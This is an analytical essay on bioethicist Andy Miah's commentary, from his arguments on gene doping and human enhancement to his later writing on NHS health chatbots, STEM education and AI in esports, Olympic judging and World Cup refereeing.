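# Andy Miah's public commentary on artificial intelligence, robots and the posthuman future

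## Miah's ethics of human enhancement before the writing on AI

Andy Miah is a British bioethicist who holds the Chair in Science Communication and Future Media at the University of Salford. He completed a doctorate on bioethics and genetic enhancement at De Montfort University in 2002, and by 2004 he was lecturing in media, bioethics and cyberculture at Paisley University. That year he published *Genetically Modified Athletes*, the book that established his reputation. His later books include *The Medicalization of Cyberspace* (2008, with Emma Rich), the edited collection *Human Futures: Art in an Age of Uncertainty* (2008), *Sport 2.0* (2017) and *Drones* (2020). He joined the board of the British Esports Association in 2020. On his website, Miah places himself in the early scholarly transhumanist community, alongside Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. His early work mostly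 concerns changes to the human body, and knowing its arguments makes his later commentary on AI easier to judge.

### Enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism

Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond what health requires. Glasses that bring a short-sighted person up to ordinary vision are a treatment, while laser surgery that gives someone sharper sight than normal is an enhancement. In *Ethical Issues Raised by Human Enhancements* (2011), Miah borrowed the phrase "better than well" to describe this aim, and added that such changes could transform what we regard as typical human functioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, work on the ethics of enhancement is overwhelmingly about biological changes to bodies and brains, and much less about external tools. A computer program that helps someone think is therefore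 a marginal case.

Miah has long doubted that anyone can draw a firm line between treatment and enhancement. In *Be Very Afraid*, a 2003 paper that the organisation Play the Game republished in 2004, he pointed out that both words depend on a standard of normal health, which changes. A doctor may call a sedentary adult healthy, though a fitter person is healthier. In-vitro fertilisation would have seemed unnatural in the 1960s but later became ordinary medicine for some people.

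Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes it as a social and political movement whose ultimate goal is to become "posthuman". Posthumanism mostly refers to a family of theories that question whether humans are separate from, or superior to, animals and machines, rather than to a later stage of transhumanism. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, for example, Herbrechter (2026) objects to the humanist habit of defining people as radically different from other animals and from technological objects.

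A transhumanist typically values human abilities and wants more of them, such as longer lives, better memories and stronger bodies, while a posthumanist doubts that those abilities ever set humans apart from other beings. A person can hold both views, and Miah has defended both, but neither follows from the other. Writers in both camps use the word "posthuman", which adds to the confusion. It can describe a being, or a condition of life, that technology has changed so much that "human" no longer describes it well.

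### The argument of *Genetically Modified Athletes*

Gene doping is the use of genetic modification to improve athletic performance. For example, an athlete might receive a gene that increases endurance by making the body produce more oxygen-carrying blood cells. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which sets the doping rules for international sport, prohibited gene doping in 2003, when no test for it existed. In a book published a year later, Miah questions whether the authorities can, or even should, keep genetic modification out of sport.

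Miah starts with the general case against doping. According to Cutter's (2005) review of the book, he sorts the objections into harm to the athlete's health and harm to the sport through cheating and unfairness. He answered the health objection briefly in *Genetically modified athletes*, a 2005 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he argued that regulation may protect athletes better than prohibition does. The unfairness objection takes longer to answer because, although breaking a rule is cheating, we need an account of what sport is for to judge whether the rule is a good one.

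In the 2003 paper, Miah argued that elite sport depends on athletes going beyond the known limits of human capability, and that they already use a great deal of technology to do it. The British hurdler Colin Jackson had running shoes modelled on his own feet. Other athletes used altitude chambers, which simulate thin air and prompt the body to adapt. Miah compared these chambers with blood doping, in which athletes store their own blood and put it back before competing. He held that the two methods have the same kind of consequence, yet the authorities allowed altitude chambers and banned blood doping. If so, the authorities cannot be relying on a clear idea of the natural athlete.

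This is a good argument against the rules as they stood but a weaker one for gene doping, because a sports authority could make the rules consistent by banning altitude chambers as well. Miah records in his notes that Jacques Rogge, then president of the International Olympic Committee, was uneasy about the chambers because he thought them artificial. Athletes do try to surpass limits, but it does not follow that every means of surpassing them is acceptable.

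*Genetically Modified Athletes* makes a positive claim about what sport should protect. According to the publisher's summary, Miah rejects the idea that "anything goes" and holds that being human matters in sport, but that genetic modification does not have to threaten it.

The argument then depends on whether "human" refers to biology or to personhood. In bioethics, personhood is a moral standing that rests on capacities such as self-consciousness rather than on membership of a species. Miah had already written in 2003 that the dangers of new technology concern personhood, or the source of what gives value to being human, and not biological humanness. The extra gene has changed the athlete's blood, but she can still reflect, make choices, train and take responsibility for how she competes. By this standard, modification would damage sport only if it damaged the person.

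Autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions, sets the limits of Miah's defence of enhancement. In *Rethinking Enhancement in Sport* (2006), he wrote that the debate must take into account the liberty of adults to modify their bodies, but also the risks to children and to athletes who enhance themselves because they feel coerced. Many elite competitors begin as children, and once enough rivals have modified themselves, an athlete who would prefer not to must choose between modification and losing. Anyone who defends gene doping on the basis of adult choice has to explain when that choice is free, and competition makes this hard to do.

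Miah also denied that a genetically modified athlete is straightforwardly a cheat. In *Is "gene doping" wrong?* (2005), he asked sports authorities to imagine a child of genetically modified parents who wants to become an elite athlete. In *Genetics, Bioethics & Sport* (2007), he again considered people who never altered themselves, such as these children, and added that if doctors come to use gene transfer as ordinary therapy, sports authorities could hardly exclude their patients. The child's case is a strong argument against a blanket ban on modified people. It is a much weaker defence of adults who buy a modification in order to win, since a rule could treat the two differently.

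Cutter reports that Miah theorised the end of the "anti-doping" mentality and suggested separate competitions for genetically enhanced athletes. In the 2005 essay, Miah argued that sport might be better off without a test for gene doping, because the authorities would then have to ask what they were trying to protect. In *Gene Doping*, a 2010 reply to an article in the journal *Science*, he called gene doping "a reality, but not a threat". In 2007 he wrote that sport could, for once, settle its ethical guidelines before the technology arrived. Years later he compared AI with genetic science.

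### The objection from vulnerability

Some scholars of doping accept that the usual arguments against it are incomplete. *Bioethics and the soft power of sport*, a 2025 paper, summarises the philosopher Sigmund Loland's view that fairness and health cannot justify a ban on their own, and need a broader understanding of what sport is meant to represent. Miah also thinks that the debate is about the values of sport. He and Loland disagree about how far an argument can rest on the difference between natural and artificial performance, which is a central theme for Loland.

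The philosopher Michael McNamee goes further in *Transhuman athletes and pathological perfectionism* (2013). He takes up the suggestion that sport may become the place where people modify human nature itself, which is very close to Miah's thesis of 2003. He argues that anyone who wants athletes to transcend humanity has failed to consider the goodness of human and athletic vulnerability. This is probably the most serious objection to Miah's position, because nothing Miah wrote about altitude chambers answers it. Even if gene doping were safe, freely chosen and open to all, McNamee could still reply that it expresses the wrong attitude to our limits.

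Miah came closest to an answer in a talk he posted in July 2013, *Justifying Human Enhancement: The Case for Posthumanity*, though he aimed it at a different philosopher. "Unlike Martha Nussbaum," he said, "I don't believe in the goodness of our fragility." He also denied that enhancement is a project of perfection or control. He thought it more likely to give people new opportunities to make a mess of their lives, and preferred that to leaving things to chance.

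This works fairly well as a reply to the charge of perfectionism, because an athlete with more red blood cells still tires, gets injured and loses. But Miah states his disagreement about vulnerability without arguing for it. In the same talk, he says he is not convinced that a life without suffering would be well lived, so he needs to explain why the frailty of the body is not among the hardships worth keeping.

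### What Miah means by "posthuman"

In the 2003 paper, Miah used "posthumanity" in a biological sense. Following the transhumanist philosopher Max More, he described it as a stage at which our capacities will exceed a human's, just as human capacities exceed an ape's. In his 2008 chapter, *A Critical History of Posthumanism*, he instead treated posthumanism as partly a way of reading the history of philosophy, and wrote that the history of the idea has no obvious beginning, middle or end. In the chapter's central passage, which Ferrando quotes in *Philosophical Posthumanism*, he wrote that a crucial premise of posthumanism is a critical stance towards the idea that humans are a superior species, and that the "post" need not mean moving beyond humanness in a biological or evolutionary way.

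In that chapter, posthumanism is primarily a criticism of human-centred thinking. It allows for a biological successor to humanity but doesn't require one. The volume's editors, Gordijn and Chadwick (2008), focused more on such a successor. In *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity*, they describe three ways people might stop being human: by fusing with electronic systems, by altering the genes that pass to later generations, or by copying the contents of a brain into a computer.

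Intelligent machines thus have a place in the book, but there is too little evidence to say that Miah's chapter offers a theory of them. In the extract on his website, he refers to "emerging technologies" in general and ties posthumanism to concerns about biology. The premise that Ferrando quotes is about the rank of humans in the natural order, and extending it from animals to machines requires a further argument. Miah was writing about AI by then, as his publication list for 2008 includes "A Deep Blue Grasshopper: Playing Games with Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in a book on chess and philosophy.

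In the 2013 talk, Miah broadened the meaning of "posthuman" again. He proposed that we think of ourselves as already posthuman, with the pursuit of enhancement as a defining feature of that life. Yet he ended by suggesting that granting certain civil rights, rather than radical technology, might produce a posthuman generation, whose members would be more willing to donate organs and blood. That is an attractive picture, but the term is no longer very informative when it covers both gene transfer and civil rights.

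### Biocultural capital

Miah's defence of gene doping rests largely on the claim that the reasons for banning it are poor. He also developed a positive argument for enhancement, based on what he called "biocultural capital". In a 2007 note on the term, he traced it partly to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose "cultural capital" consists of the knowledge, skills and manners that give a person standing. People gain biocultural capital when they pursue the same kind of advantage or distinction by altering their bodies. In *Human Enhancement* (2009), a reply to the legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman, Miah gave tattoos and body piercing as early examples and cosmetic surgery as a current one. He called accumulating this capital the principal justification for enhancement, and predicted that it would make people more varied, much as fashion does.

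*Justifying Human Enhancement: The Accumulation of Biocultural Capital* (2013) is Miah's fullest statement of his position. It compares enhancement with buying a new phone, learning a language or exercising. His main example is a person who alters their digestion so that unhealthy food no longer harms them. This change is an enhancement for someone who loves that food, but it is worth nothing to someone who has no desire for it, and no general fact about human good settles whether it is an enhancement. Miah himself raises the objection that a twelve-year-old with this modification might live on McDonald's and never develop other tastes. He thinks it is too early to panic, since people may learn moderation as they get used to the new choice.

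He therefore concludes that nobody can give a reason why all people should enhance themselves in a particular way, and that the state should not impose enhancements on anyone. He links this to "morphological freedom", the transhumanist principle that people may reshape their own bodies. The freedom does not extend to modifying others, and he gives the genetic engineering of embryos as an example. The twelve-year-old is an awkward illustration because an argument about free adult decisions is weakest when applied to a child.

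McNamee and his colleague Steven Edwards had already raised the main difficulty in 2006. In a passage quoted on a BMJ blog, they challenged transhumanists to show that enhancement amounts to more than "an extension of individual choice and consumption". Comparing enhancement to buying a phone comes close to conceding their point. The term cultural capital also raises a worry about inequality, because Bourdieu used it to explain how privileged families keep their advantages. Miah addressed inequality in the July 2013 talk. He accepted that a society that fails to meet basic needs cannot justify raising the upper level of human functioning, and he cited unnamed research that people on low incomes would gain most from higher intelligence. But in the essay he also expects most enhancements to be sold on a commercial market, where people who can pay are served first.

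### Principles to look for in the later commentary

Three patterns of reasoning recur often enough in Miah's work on enhancement to look for them in his writing on AI, though he never set out a list of principles. One is to judge a new technology by comparing it with those people already accept, as he did when he compared gene doping with altitude chambers. Such a comparison can show that a rule is arbitrary, but it can also obscure what is new about the technology.

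He also bases human value on personhood and choice, not on an unaltered body or tasks that only humans can do. This view gives adults wide freedom over themselves. It offers less guidance when one party chooses a technology and another has to live with the results, as when a hospital or employer adopts an AI system.

Miah prefers regulation, good information and early public debate to prohibition, and he refuses to wait for certainty. In the 2013 talk he said nobody could guarantee that television, cars or the telephone would make the world better either. This attitude is reasonable for a tattoo, where the person taking the risk is the one who may regret it, but it needs more support for a technology whose risks fall on other people.

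## Health chatbots and the ethics of science, 2017 to 2023

In January 2017, Miah and Emma Rich, a health researcher at the University of Bath, published *How artificial intelligence could provide some respite for the NHS* on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article discussed a plan by Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to offer a medical chatbot to a million people in London.

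### The NHS trial of Babylon's app

The chatbot, from the private company Babylon Health, gave patients an alternative to NHS 111, the telephone line for non-emergency medical problems. Patients typed in their symptoms and the chatbot replied with questions. It could then advise them to seek medical help, visit a pharmacy or look after themselves at home. According to Tech City News (2017), the exchange usually took around 12 messages and a minute and a half. Digital Health News reported that the trial would run for six months in four London boroughs and the chatbot would work without human intervention.

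Triage, or sorting patients by urgency, is different from diagnosis, which means identifying the illness. Rich and Miah describe the app as making initial diagnoses, with human consultations to follow, but a patient the chatbot sent to a pharmacy might never speak to a doctor.

Rich and Miah's case for the app was mostly about resources. They pointed to a growing burden of illness and a lasting shortage of money, and wrote that "perhaps AI has the answer". A chatbot could answer simple inquiries at any hour, and some people would rather text than talk on the phone. They also rejected the idea that more technology must make care less human, arguing that good health care has always combined efficient systems with attention to the patient.

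Doctors had already objected. Chaand Nagpaul, who chaired the British Medical Association's GP committee, said the app would rely "slavishly" on algorithms and could not replace trained clinicians. But as Digital Health News pointed out, the people answering NHS 111 calls had no clinical training and already followed computer algorithms. This argument resembles Miah's old one about altitude chambers and blood doping, and it has the same weakness. It shows that the chatbot differed little from the telephone line, but a critic can object to both. Some GPs did, having called in 2015 for the NHS to scrap the telephone service.

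Rich and Miah had their own reservations about whether patients would understand a list of possible diagnoses, trust it or follow the advice. They also asked how developers would adapt the software to differences in geography, capacity and cultural identity. A patient describing chest pain in a second language, for instance, may not use words the program recognizes. Rich and Miah's most practical recommendation was to run trials among people with little money, poor internet access or limited experience of technology, who are the most likely to have trouble and whom a trial of confident smartphone users would miss.

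### A Bill of Health Data Rights

Rich and Miah thought the ownership and privacy of data might be the biggest question. They suggested that we may need a "Bill of Health Data Rights" to limit how companies exploit patients' data, and said work on it must start now. They gave the idea one sentence and did not list any rights. Judging by the questions before it, the bill would let patients move their health data between services over time and would require companies to keep it safe.

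This goes further than Miah's essays on enhancement, which relied heavily on adult choice. Someone who agrees to a two-minute chat about a rash has not agreed to everything the company might later do with the answers. But the proposal conflicts with another part of the article. Rich and Miah expected health apps to become more efficient as they gathered "big data" from their users, and mentioned that Google's DeepMind wanted to mine NHS data to diagnose illness earlier. Strict limits on data use could slow those improvements. A bill of rights would have to specify which uses need the patient's permission, which the article does not do.

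### Doctors against symptom checkers

Rich and Miah also questioned the assumption that a computer's advice would be more neutral and accurate than a person's, citing a recent study in which doctors "vastly outperformed" algorithms. According to Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine*, researchers gave 234 doctors of internal medicine a set of 45 written cases, with at least 20 doctors working on each case. The doctors, who could not examine anyone or order tests, named the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. The researchers compared their answers with those of 23 symptom checkers, which according to ACEP Now included programs from WebMD and the Mayo Clinic.

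The results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in October 2016. The figures by type of case come from the Los Angeles Times' *Your phone may be smart, but your doctor still knows more* (2016).

| Correct diagnosis | Doctors | Symptom checkers |
|---|---|---|
| In first place, all cases | 72% | 34% |
| In the top three, all cases | 84% | 51% |
| In first place, common conditions | 70% | 38% |
| In first place, uncommon conditions | 76% | 28% |
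| In first place, less serious cases | 65% | 41% |
| In first place, more serious cases | 79% | 24% |

The gap was widest in the serious cases. Even so, the study was weak evidence about the London trial because it measured diagnosis, and a program that fails to recognise meningitis may still send the patient to hospital. It also probably did not include Babylon's tool. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* notes that the same team had already run the 45 cases through 23 symptom checkers in 2015. Babylon did not launch its triage tool until June 2016. In a demonstration that month, the tool usually gave more cautious advice than a clinician did. Such caution protects patients but sends more of them to the doctors the app was supposed to relieve.

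### What happened to Babylon

NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (2017) covered the Babylon pilot and three others, in areas with about 4.5 million people. It concluded that an online service could be safe and could take some work from the telephone line. It did not compare the four products, and it listed the short pilots and the small size of some groups as limitations. It is therefore better evidence for online triage in general than for Babylon's app.

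The evidence that the online tools eased demand on the NHS was mixed. HSJ, a trade publication for health managers, reported that only 6% of the target population switched to them, and that one in five users ended up on the telephone line anyway. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, an NHS England official said that the online pilots sent about 40% of users to primary care, while separate NHS England data for NHS 111 put the share at 59% in September. The lower online share suggests that the tools reduced demand for primary care, but their users were disproportionately young and may have had milder problems to begin with. In north-west London, health managers dropped plans for a separate pilot after focus groups warned that people might game the symptom checker to get a GP appointment. HSJ reported that the managers concluded the checker was unlikely to reduce demand.

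In November 2017, Babylon and a London surgery launched GP at Hand, an NHS practice that offered consultations by smartphone. Iacobucci (2018) reported in *Smartphone GP consultation app cost CCG £150 000 in first two months* that the practice's patient list grew from 4,970 to 16,117 in two months, and that NHS managers linked the demand to extra hospital activity. Critics complained that most of its patients were young and healthy. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD concludes that Babylon's service worsened inequality in the NHS because older and sicker people found it harder to use. Later evidence has therefore supported Rich and Miah's concern about unequal access. Miah wrote about access again years later, when discussing translation.

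Babylon collapsed in August 2023 after a planned merger fell through. According to Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023), Babylon sold its clinical services business to the American company eMed, while the division that held its symptom checker filed to appoint administrators. GP at Hand stayed open. Pulse's *GP at Hand ‘not impacted’ by Babylon UK insolvency* reports that the administrators described it as a completely separate partnership.

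INSEAD's case study mentions years of warnings that Babylon had overhyped its technology and not tested it properly. Babylon's bankruptcy strengthens the argument for health data rights, because when a company like this fails, someone has to decide who gets its patients' data. It isn't evidence of how accurate the symptom checker was. By the time Babylon went bankrupt, 700,000 people in Britain had used its platforms, according to The Independent's *Firm behind NHS GP at Hand service places two divisions into administration*.

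### AI diagnosis since 2017

The finding that doctors vastly outperform algorithms is now out of date. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises studies in which large language models did better than doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses and recommending treatment. Ateev Mehrotra, the senior author of the 2016 study, called the programs of the time "clearly inferior", but said that researchers would need to study later generations, which might be more accurate.

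Symptom checkers also seem to have improved at triage. In 2025, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reported 91% accuracy and 94% safety for one checker. The researchers tested it only on real cases that health services had triaged wrongly. This makes the test demanding, but it also means the results don't show whether the checker is better than people overall.

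These results change the question about trust. Rich and Miah asked whether patients would trust the machine, and expected a human consultation to come after its advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (August 2026) summarised a *JAMA* article warning that a doctor's supervision may sometimes make the result less accurate, since doctors are not always good at judging when to trust a model. Some developers try to help with that judgement. The system examined in *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) shows its recommendations to the doctor during a video consultation, but withholds them when its confidence is low.

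### Against STEM as a category

Many of the questions in the 2017 article were about people, such as who would use the app and who would be left out. A computer science student could easily finish a degree without studying such questions. Miah (2022) argued that this is a general fault in how universities organise knowledge. In *After 30 years of STEM, it is time to move on*, a January 2022 essay for *Times Higher Education*, he criticised the habit of grouping science, technology, engineering and mathematics under one acronym and giving them priority.

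Miah accepted that the label may once have drawn people into subjects that lacked skilled workers. But he thought it had also created an intellectual elitism, in which other subjects lost standing in education and then in society. In the essay's only remark about AI, he wrote that anxieties about science "in a moral and historical vacuum" were particularly acute for AI, advanced robotics and social media.

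Other critics of STEM had proposed rival acronyms. STEAM adds the arts, and MESH stands for media literacy, ethics, sociology and history. Miah rejected this approach because any new grouping of subjects would leave others out. He wanted courses that combine knowledge from across the university. He argued that engineers can't do their work well if they ignore its effects on the natural world, and that medical advances won't be fair if researchers ignore how they affect different communities.

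That is persuasive as a claim about what engineers need to know. But a degree has a limited number of hours, so more history leaves less time for mathematics, and Miah doesn't say what should be cut. He also suggests that a more historical science education would already have dealt better with inclusivity and justice, but he gives no example of a university or country where this happened.

Three months later, Miah took part in an event about AI and digital identity at the Edinburgh Science Festival. The University of Salford lists it as a keynote by Miah (2022), *Trust in Me: Data and Artificial Intelligence*, but Edinburgh Science Festival's *2022 Programme* (2022) describes a discussion Miah hosted between the futurist Tracey Follows and Kate Devlin, an expert on how people relate to AI. The event's themes included ownership, privacy and control, which were also concerns in the 2017 article,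 but neither listing gives Miah's own views.

### The review of *Oppenheimer*

Miah wrote about science education again in August 2023, when he was academic lead for the ethics of AI at Salford. *‘Oppenheimer’ is a warning against the pursuit of STEM* (Miah, 2023) reviewed the film about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Before discussing the bomb, Miah admired the character's willingness to collaborate and his sense of purpose, which he thought very few modern academics manage to maintain.

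Miah begins by arguing that researchers can't control what others do with their discoveries. Most research will never be as destructive as Oppenheimer's, but much of it could have grotesque uses, sometimes long after the original work. Oppenheimer saw the danger and persuaded himself that knowledge of the bomb would be enough to deter the world from making it. The film presents this as naive and also casts doubt on his belief that the Americans were the good guys.

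Miah then considers why governments pursue such weapons anyway. He writes that nobody really knows what global peace requires, and that academics mostly stay out of politics. Without better political judgement, he argues, even established democracies decide it is safest to stay one step ahead of their enemies, and they invest in science to do so. He concludes that pursuing science for its own sake, without moral and social insight, keeps the world in a state of tension, and he asks how many AI courses make time for ethical debate. He calls the lack of such teaching "a gaping hole" in the longer version on his website, *What Oppenheimer teaches us about science*.

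He doesn't count the courses, so the gap he describes in the curriculum is an impression from someone who works in the field. He uses AI as an example of a neglectful curriculum and does not claim that it could be as dangerous as the bomb. One reader commented that the review never explains how to tell the mindless pursuit of science from the acceptable kind, and asked whether Einstein and Marie Curie had been guilty of it. The complaint is fair, because curiosity with no practical aim has produced much valuable science.

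A bigger difficulty is that ethics teaching does not obviously solve the problem Miah describes. Suppose two rival countries would both be safer if neither built a particular weapon. Each still has a reason to build it, because the worst outcome is to be the only one without it. If ethics courses persuade some scientists in one country to refuse the work, the government can hire others. If so many refuse that the project fails, the rival gets ahead, which is what the government feared. The teaching would have to work in both countries, and each government would need to know it had worked in the other.

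The history of the atomic bomb supports the same point. Some of Oppenheimer's colleagues saw the ethical problems in their work but had very little power over the decision to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee of project scientists under the physicist James Franck urged the American government not to launch an unannounced nuclear attack on Japan. The government dropped two bombs that August.

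Ethics teaching might still help indirectly. Miah argues that political judgement is poor and that academics are absent from politics, so the natural remedy is to involve more scientists in diplomacy. Researchers who understand both a weapon and the politics around it could help governments negotiate limits and check that rivals keep to them. That would change each side's incentives, but the review recommends changing only what universities teach.

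His proposal works better for a technology like Babylon's chatbot. The company had competitors, but no enemy was forcing it to hurry. A developer who had studied unequal access to technology might have tested the app on older and poorer patients before offering it to a million people, and the NHS could have required such testing.

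## AI in esports and at the Olympic Games, 2020 to 2024

Miah's career began with sport, and he was still writing about it in the years of the chatbot article and the essays on STEM. In *Sport 2.0* (2017), he argues that sport should stop treating physical and digital life as separate and become a mixed-reality experience, and he asks why sports should not move entirely into the virtual world. He was more cautious when Sportcal, a sports business publication, pressed him on this. He said there would always be a market for live events, that competitors need to be in one place to have a level playing field, and that digital technology would add new sports instead of replacing the old ones. He also said that a technology's value comes into question when it "de-skills" a sport. In *Thought-provoking perspectives on the future of sports* (2018), the sociologist Anne Tjønndal admits that she read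 the book several times and still had trouble grasping what "Sport 2.0" was.

### The 2020 panel on AI and esports

Esports is organised competitive video gaming. On 23 July 2020, Miah joined an online panel about esports and AI in the "AI for Good" series. The United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Global Esports Federation were the organisers. The Global Esports Federation (2021) later listed Miah as a member of one of its commissions, so he had ties to the industry. ITU's *How AI is democratizing innovation in esports and beyond* and Rupprecht's (2020) report *AI for Good Global Dialogue on esports* both describe the discussion.

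Miah's main point was that people can learn from losing to a machine. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar program had defeated some of the best players at the strategy game StarCraft. Miah quoted one beaten player, who said the computer had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of, so there might be ways of playing that nobody had fully explored. Miah concluded that technology pushes us to think about what we can contribute and to work in partnership with machines.

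The StarCraft example shows that a program can teach experts something. It is weaker evidence for partnership, because AlphaStar was the opponent. The partnership comes later, when the player studies the games and uses what he has learned. He still has to play the next match without the program's help, because otherwise it is no longer a contest between two people.

Miah also argued that esports could improve public health. Teams were developing AI systems to monitor players' injuries, stress and sleep, and he expected health services to extend these systems to wider populations, including in places with little infrastructure. Neither account gives an example of a system that had been extended in this way. In 2017, Rich and Miah had worried that people with poor internet access would struggle to use a medical chatbot. A system designed for professional gamers, who have excellent equipment,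 could be even harder for them to use.

The other speakers raised more of the risks. Chong Geng Ng of the Singapore Esports Association predicted that AI would make virtual worlds cheaper to build, but warned that people could use it for "twisted purposes". Bryn Balcombe, founder of a group concerned with the safety of self-driving vehicles, asked who would have access to the technology. The host, LJ Rich, brought up "AI doping", meaning help from AI during a competition. Ursula Romero, a sports broadcasting executive, compared it to cyclists receiving information through a headset.

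In *Artificial Intelligence and Esports*, a blog post from the same week, Miah wrote that the panel had covered the possibility that AI "may just save the world from a range of catastrophic risks". He didn't name the speaker, the risks or how AI would prevent them. Neither ITU nor Rupprecht records anyone making this argument. The closest match in their accounts is Miah's own claim about public health. The panel met during the Covid-19 pandemic, so he may have been thinking of disease, but that is a guess. The remark shouldn't be treated as a position Miah has defended.

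The post also promised a full article on these subjects, but the article apparently never appeared. Miah's list of his *Esports* work includes no later article on AI and esports. His 2021 journal article, *The esports question for the Olympic movement*, is about whether esports belong in the Olympic movement.

Miah returned to AI in a 2021 interview on the FUTURES Podcast, *Esports w/ Prof. Andy Miah*. The host, Luke Robert Mason, asked whether access to AI might help some athletes and hinder others. Miah agreed, said this had probably long been true of technology, and mentioned chambers that simulate altitude. He then advised people in elite sport to find partners among technology companies. He had used the same comparison to defend gene doping, but here it shows only that unequal access is an old problem, which an athlete from a poor country can't solve by looking for a sponsor.

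Mason also asked why sport would need human competitors at all. Miah replied that people feel there is something "quintessentially human" about games that no computer simulation had yet replicated. Citing *Robot Wars*, a television contest between home-built machines, he said audiences have limited interest in a battle between machines and want a human contest "one step behind it". He still expected people to watch AI systems compete against each other.

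### The article on the Paris Games

In August 2024, during the Summer Olympics, Miah published *Paris Olympics 2024* on The Conversation. Much of the article is about the Games' income, 61% of which came from television rights. Miah thought the International Olympic Committee (IOC) was betting on gaming and streaming to replace some of the television money, and he saw AI as part of this larger change. The IOC had just launched its Olympic AI Agenda, a plan for using AI in sport. Standaert (2026) writes in *AI is coming to Olympic judging* that the agenda made AI central to future Games.

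Miah listed many different uses of AI. Organisers and teams were using it to analyse performances, check for doping, identify security threats and help with broadcasting. It also helped design personalised bedding for the athletes' village, coloured black-and-white film, and produced results stories and commentary. The list leaves out scheduling and transport, though Axios' *AI is playing a bigger role at the 2026 Olympics* (2026) later called logistics AI's most important role at the Winter Games in Milan and Cortina.

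He then asked whether AI might be better than a person at scanning a dive and assessing its quality. He left the question open, but said opinion was divided and some people feared AI would replace human judgement.

AI could probably do part of the judging in diving. A dive lasts about two seconds, and a camera system could measure the diver's angle on entering the water more consistently than the human eye can. But someone still has to decide how much that angle should count relative to a graceful take-off. If developers train the system on past scores, it will learn past judges' preferences, including any unfair ones. If they write the standard themselves, they take over a job that used to belong to the sport's officials, and the camera's greater accuracy doesn't settle who should do that job.

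### Automated reporting and accountability

The article's best argument is about journalism. Miah pointed out that companies increasingly worry about bad publicity and that news organisations employ fewer reporters. He feared that automated reporting would make this worse and that the officials overseeing major events would no longer face enough questions.

This worry applies even if AI writes well. Suppose a program turns the timing data from a 100-metre final into an accurate report within seconds. The report won't include why the organisers replaced a judge the night before, because that isn't in the data. To cover that, a reporter has to ask questions the organisers would rather avoid, and work for someone willing to publish the answers. A better program could make the problem worse, since an editor is more likely to cut a reporter's job if the automatic stories are good.

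The 2024 article doesn't mention the Russian doping whistleblower Grigory Rodchenkov, though his case would have been a strong example. Miah had spoken in 2017 on a panel about *Icarus*, a documentary about Rodchenkov. According to Sportcal, he said that it "takes a filmmaker to expose these problems", because drug testers and intelligence officers had failed to do so.

Results stories involve less investigation than almost anything else in sports journalism, so a newspaper could automate them and give its reporters more time to investigate. Whether this happens depends on what publishers do with the money they save, and Miah offers no evidence about that. The way Olympic organisers describe AI gives some reason for concern. According to FrancsJeux's *AI, an omnipresent "facilitator" in the broadcasting of the Games* (2026), they value it for storytelling, showcasing athletes and stimulating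 public interest, which are reasonable aims for an organiser but don't involve asking officials difficult questions.

### What happened after Paris

Miah's most confident claim in the article was that the IOC's approval of a separate Olympic Esports Games, with the first due in Saudi Arabia in 2025, ended speculation about whether esports would ever make it into the Olympics. In February 2025, the IOC postponed the event to 2027. That October it ended its cooperation with the Saudi organisers, 14 months into a planned 12-year partnership, according to Reuters' *Olympics-IOC and Saudi Arabia end 12-year Esports deal early* (2025). CGTN (2025) reports that the IOC remained committed to the idea.

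By May 2026, Miah was describing the IOC's position as "pause and reflect". In *The Olympic Esports Reset*, he called this a moment to explore new possibilities and said he was still optimistic. His observations about AI don't depend on the event taking place, but he had treated an announcement as a settled result, which is a good reason to be careful with his other forecasts.

Miah's question about judging proved relevant. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that AI judging was coming to gymnastics. In November 2025 the first Olympic AI Forum discussed how AI could support judges, and in February 2026 Standaert wrote that the IOC was considering such support for figure skating at the Winter Games. Standaert added that trust, legitimacy and cultural values may matter as much as technical accuracy.

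Under these plans, AI would help human judges, so fears that it will replace them look premature. But its help can still make judges less independent. Accepting the machine's measurement is easy to defend if the crowd complains, whereas a judge who overrules it has to explain why, so most judges may simply accept it after a few seasons.

Miah described a similar problem in football in *How artificial intelligence is driving the FIFA World Cup this year* (2026). Ingenia's *Football by numbers* (2026) reports that the tournament's organisers planned to scan all 1,248 players and use the resulting 3D models to make offside decisions more precise. Miah warned that precise-looking graphics can make a disputed decision feel more settled than it is, because they suggest objectivity even though the system behind them has assumptions and margins of error. He was also concerned that a single company,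 Lenovo, would make editorial choices about how billions of people saw such moments. Axios' *The World Cup's AI assist* (2026) points out that Lenovo was both a sponsor and an official technology partner.

The tournament soon produced such a dispute. On 26 June, Iran's Shoja Khalilzadeh scored in the 93rd minute against Egypt, apparently sending his country to the knockout stage for the first time. A long video review followed. Anisi (2026), in *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup*, suggests that people may remember the tournament for this sort of drama instead of its football.

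Miah's warning about graphics is more precise than anything he wrote about judging in 2024, because he explains how a tool can gain authority while a human referee remains formally in charge. But the warning conflicts with his claim in the same post that making video decisions easier to see is "an unambiguous improvement". Clearer pictures help fans understand a decision, but they can also hide how uncertain it was. Broadcasters could show that uncertainty by drawing the offside line as a band as wide as the system's margin of error.

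In January 2026, concern about AI doping led the International Esports Federation (IESF) and the South Korean city of Busan to publish a research report with 27 ethics guidelines for esports. According to IESF's *World Esports AI Ethics Guidelines Research Report Released* (2026), ten apply to all training and competition, and others cover preparation, live play and officiating separately. The guidelines are based on the principle that esports should remain a test of human skill, strategy and teamwork. The report also includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI, a sample table of penalties and a proposal for a group of ethics officers to oversee the rules.

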